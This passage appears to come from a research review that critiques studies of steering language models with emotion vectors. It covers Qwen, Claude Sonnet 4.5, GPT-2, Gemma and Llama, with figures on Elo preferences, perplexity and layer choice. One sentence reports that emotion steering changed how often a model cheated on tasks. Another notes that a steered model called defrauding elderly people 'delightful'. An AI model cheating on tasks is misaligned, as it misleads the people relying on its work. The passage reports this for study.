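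Steering was much less effective in Qwen, where it worked in over 92% of cases for happiness and surprise but in less than 5% for anger, sadness, fear and disgust. Wang and colleagues suggest that safety training makes the model resist negative emotions. But the same model wrote angry replies in 96% of cases when the prompt told it to, so the training would have to block steering but not the instruction. The circuits also produced disgust every time but anger in only 18% of cases, although both are negative emotions. Steering the base version of Qwen would test the explanation directly.

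The evidence that particular components matter is mixed. The researchers chose neurons whose output lies along the emotion direction, then measured the effect of removing them by the projection onto that same direction. Removing these neurons therefore has to lower the projection more than removing random ones, at least within the same layer. The emotion in the replies is a better test, but the researchers used only the projection when they compared the chosen components with random ones.

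In Qwen, removing one random head per layer lowered the projection by 128.5, more than removing the top-ranked head did for five of the six emotions. A few neurons don't account for most of the effect either. For anger, removing the top eight neurons in each layer lowered the projection by 297, compared with 837 for the top 512.

### Preferences and replies in Claude

Sofroniew and colleagues found that emotion vectors predict which activities Claude Sonnet 4.5 chooses. To test whether the vectors also affect those choices, they split the 64 activities into two equal groups. They then steered the middle layers at a strength of 0.5, only at the words describing the activities in one group.

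The "blissful" vector raised the Elo score of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that the model had chosen half the time against a given rival would win about 77% of the time after a gain of 212 points, and about 15% after a loss of 303. Across the 35 vectors tested, those that had correlated positively with preference raised the scores and those that had correlated negatively lowered them. The correlation between these earlier correlations and the effects of steering was r = 0.85.

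This is good evidence that the model uses something along these directions, because disruption alone would not produce such an ordered pattern of gains and losses. But much of the effect may come from a single pleasant–unpleasant axis rather than 35 separate emotions, because an emotion's correlation with preference tends to rise with its valence (r = 0.76).

Strong steering also obscured what the activities were. When the researchers asked the model to describe defrauding elderly people while steering with "blissful" at strength 0.3, its response described this as "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At 0.5, the strength used in the preference test, the response no longer mentioned fraud and was about making someone's day brighter. The change in Elo may therefore have occurred because the model no longer represented the activity accurately and chose the option with the more pleasant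 signal, rather than because it came to prefer the same activity.

Steering also supports the idea that Claude represents its own emotion and the user's separately. The user wrote only "Hi, Claude." When steered with the vector for the current speaker's fear, the model wrote that it didn't know what to do and needed help. The vector for the other speaker's fear made it tell the user that they were safe, and the vector for the other speaker's anger made it apologize. Each result is a single sample, and several of the other samples are barely coherent.

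Steering with emotion vectors also changed how often the model behaved in misaligned ways, such as cheating on tasks.

### Steering open models and losing fluency

Jeong's first study steered nine open models with 124 million to 3 billion parameters. As measured by a separate classifier, the emotion of the text shifted in the expected direction in 37 of 40 comparisons. The clearest case was GPT-2, steered from an aggressive text towards calm. Raising the steering strength from 0.01 to 0.02 reduced the classifier's probability of anger from 0.945 to 0.041 and increased its probability of joy from 0.001 to 0.527.

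Jeong did not compare steering with emotion vectors to steering with random directions. This comparison matters in a test such as turning an aggressive text calm, because steering that merely disrupts the aggressive text might also count as a success. The study also reports large increases in the projection onto each emotion vector, but adding a vector to a hidden state automatically increases that projection.

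Jeong used smaller strengths than the 0.5 used on Claude, but added the vector at every layer. In a model with 28 layers, adding 5% of the hidden state's length at each layer would total 1.4 times that length if it stayed constant. To measure the damage, Jeong compared the text's perplexity, a measure of how poorly another language model predicts a text, at strengths 0.005 and 0.05.

| Model | Perplexity at 0.005 | Perplexity at 0.05 |
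|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 29.8 | 52.1 |
| Gemma-2 2B, base | 29.8 | 5.0 |
| Gemma-2 2B, tuned | 47.5 | 41.4 |
| Gemma-3 1B, base | 39.8 | 25.1 |
| Gemma-3 1B, tuned | 60.5 | 19.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, base | 14.9 | 1,869.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, tuned | 28.7 | 1,252.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, base | 78.8 | 958.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, tuned | 40.8 | 958.8 |

The Llama and Qwen models became incoherent, and Qwen began to mix in Chinese words. Gemma-3's perplexity fell because the model repeated words such as "contentment", which makes a text easy to predict. A classifier might still label such a text as happy, so a high success rate doesn't guarantee usable writing. Jeong describes Gemma-2's output as coherent, but the base version's perplexity fell even further than Gemma-3's, which could also be due to repetition.

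In *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering*, Yong, Chang and colleagues (2026) measured how much steering a model towards an emotion changes the meaning of its replies. They steered two Qwen2.5 models and Llama 3.1 8B towards eight emotions, and GPT-4o rated the emotion in the replies from 0 to 100. The similarity column compares Qwen2.5-7B's steered replies with its unsteered ones, where 1 means identical.

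| α | Emotion score | Similarity in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.54 | 1.000 |
| 5 | 72.50 | 0.918 |
| 10 | 76.19 | 0.887 |
| 50 | 84.19 | 0.801 |

The emotion score rises steadily while the replies become less similar to the original. Some of this difference may not come from steering, because the model sampled its words at random and two unsteered replies to the same message would also differ. The first row compares each reply with itself, so the similarity between separate unsteered replies would be a better baseline.

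Yong and colleagues' description of their emotion vectors is also puzzling. They say they measure how the hidden state shifts between a neutral and an emotional reply to the same scenario, then subtract the average shift for that emotion. Most studies would use this average as the emotion vector. Subtracting it should centre every emotion on the same point, but their plot of the shifts after subtraction shows a separate cluster for each emotion, so the actual computation probably differed from the description.

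### Decoding layers and steering layers

Yong and colleagues steered only at the last layer because their probes were most accurate there. This assumes that the best layer for reading an emotion is also the best for changing it.

In the Claude study, the correlation between emotion vectors and preferences was about the same at every layer tested, but steering with "blissful" and "hostile" strongly affected preferences only in the middle layers. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that attention heads there may read the emotion at each activity's tokens when the model chooses between activities. Later processing could overwrite a change made in an earlier layer, and a change made after the middle layers would come too late to affect those heads.

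Steering at the last layer can still change the tone of a reply. If U is the unembedding matrix, then apart from a final rescaling, the logits become

U(h + αv) = Uh + αUv.

The term αUv is the same at every step, whatever the text is about, so steering there gives emotional words a fixed bonus. No layers remain to compute what the emotion implies for the content of the reply, and the steering can influence later steps only through the words the model has already written. This may be enough to make a reply sound warmer, which was the aim of Yong and colleagues, but it is less suited to changing a judgement or a choice.

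Tak and colleagues found a similar contrast within one small model. Adding the direction for an emotion label worked in many layers from layer 9 onwards if the addition was large enough, while changing an appraisal worked as expected only in layers 9 to 11. The label is already close to the answer, so the model needs little further processing to write it, whereas a changed appraisal must first alter the model's inference about the emotion.

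To compare layers fairly, a researcher would steer one layer at a time, using emotion vectors and random directions of the same relative length, and separately measure the tone of the replies, the model's choices and its fluency. The best layer to steer could well be different for each of these three measures.
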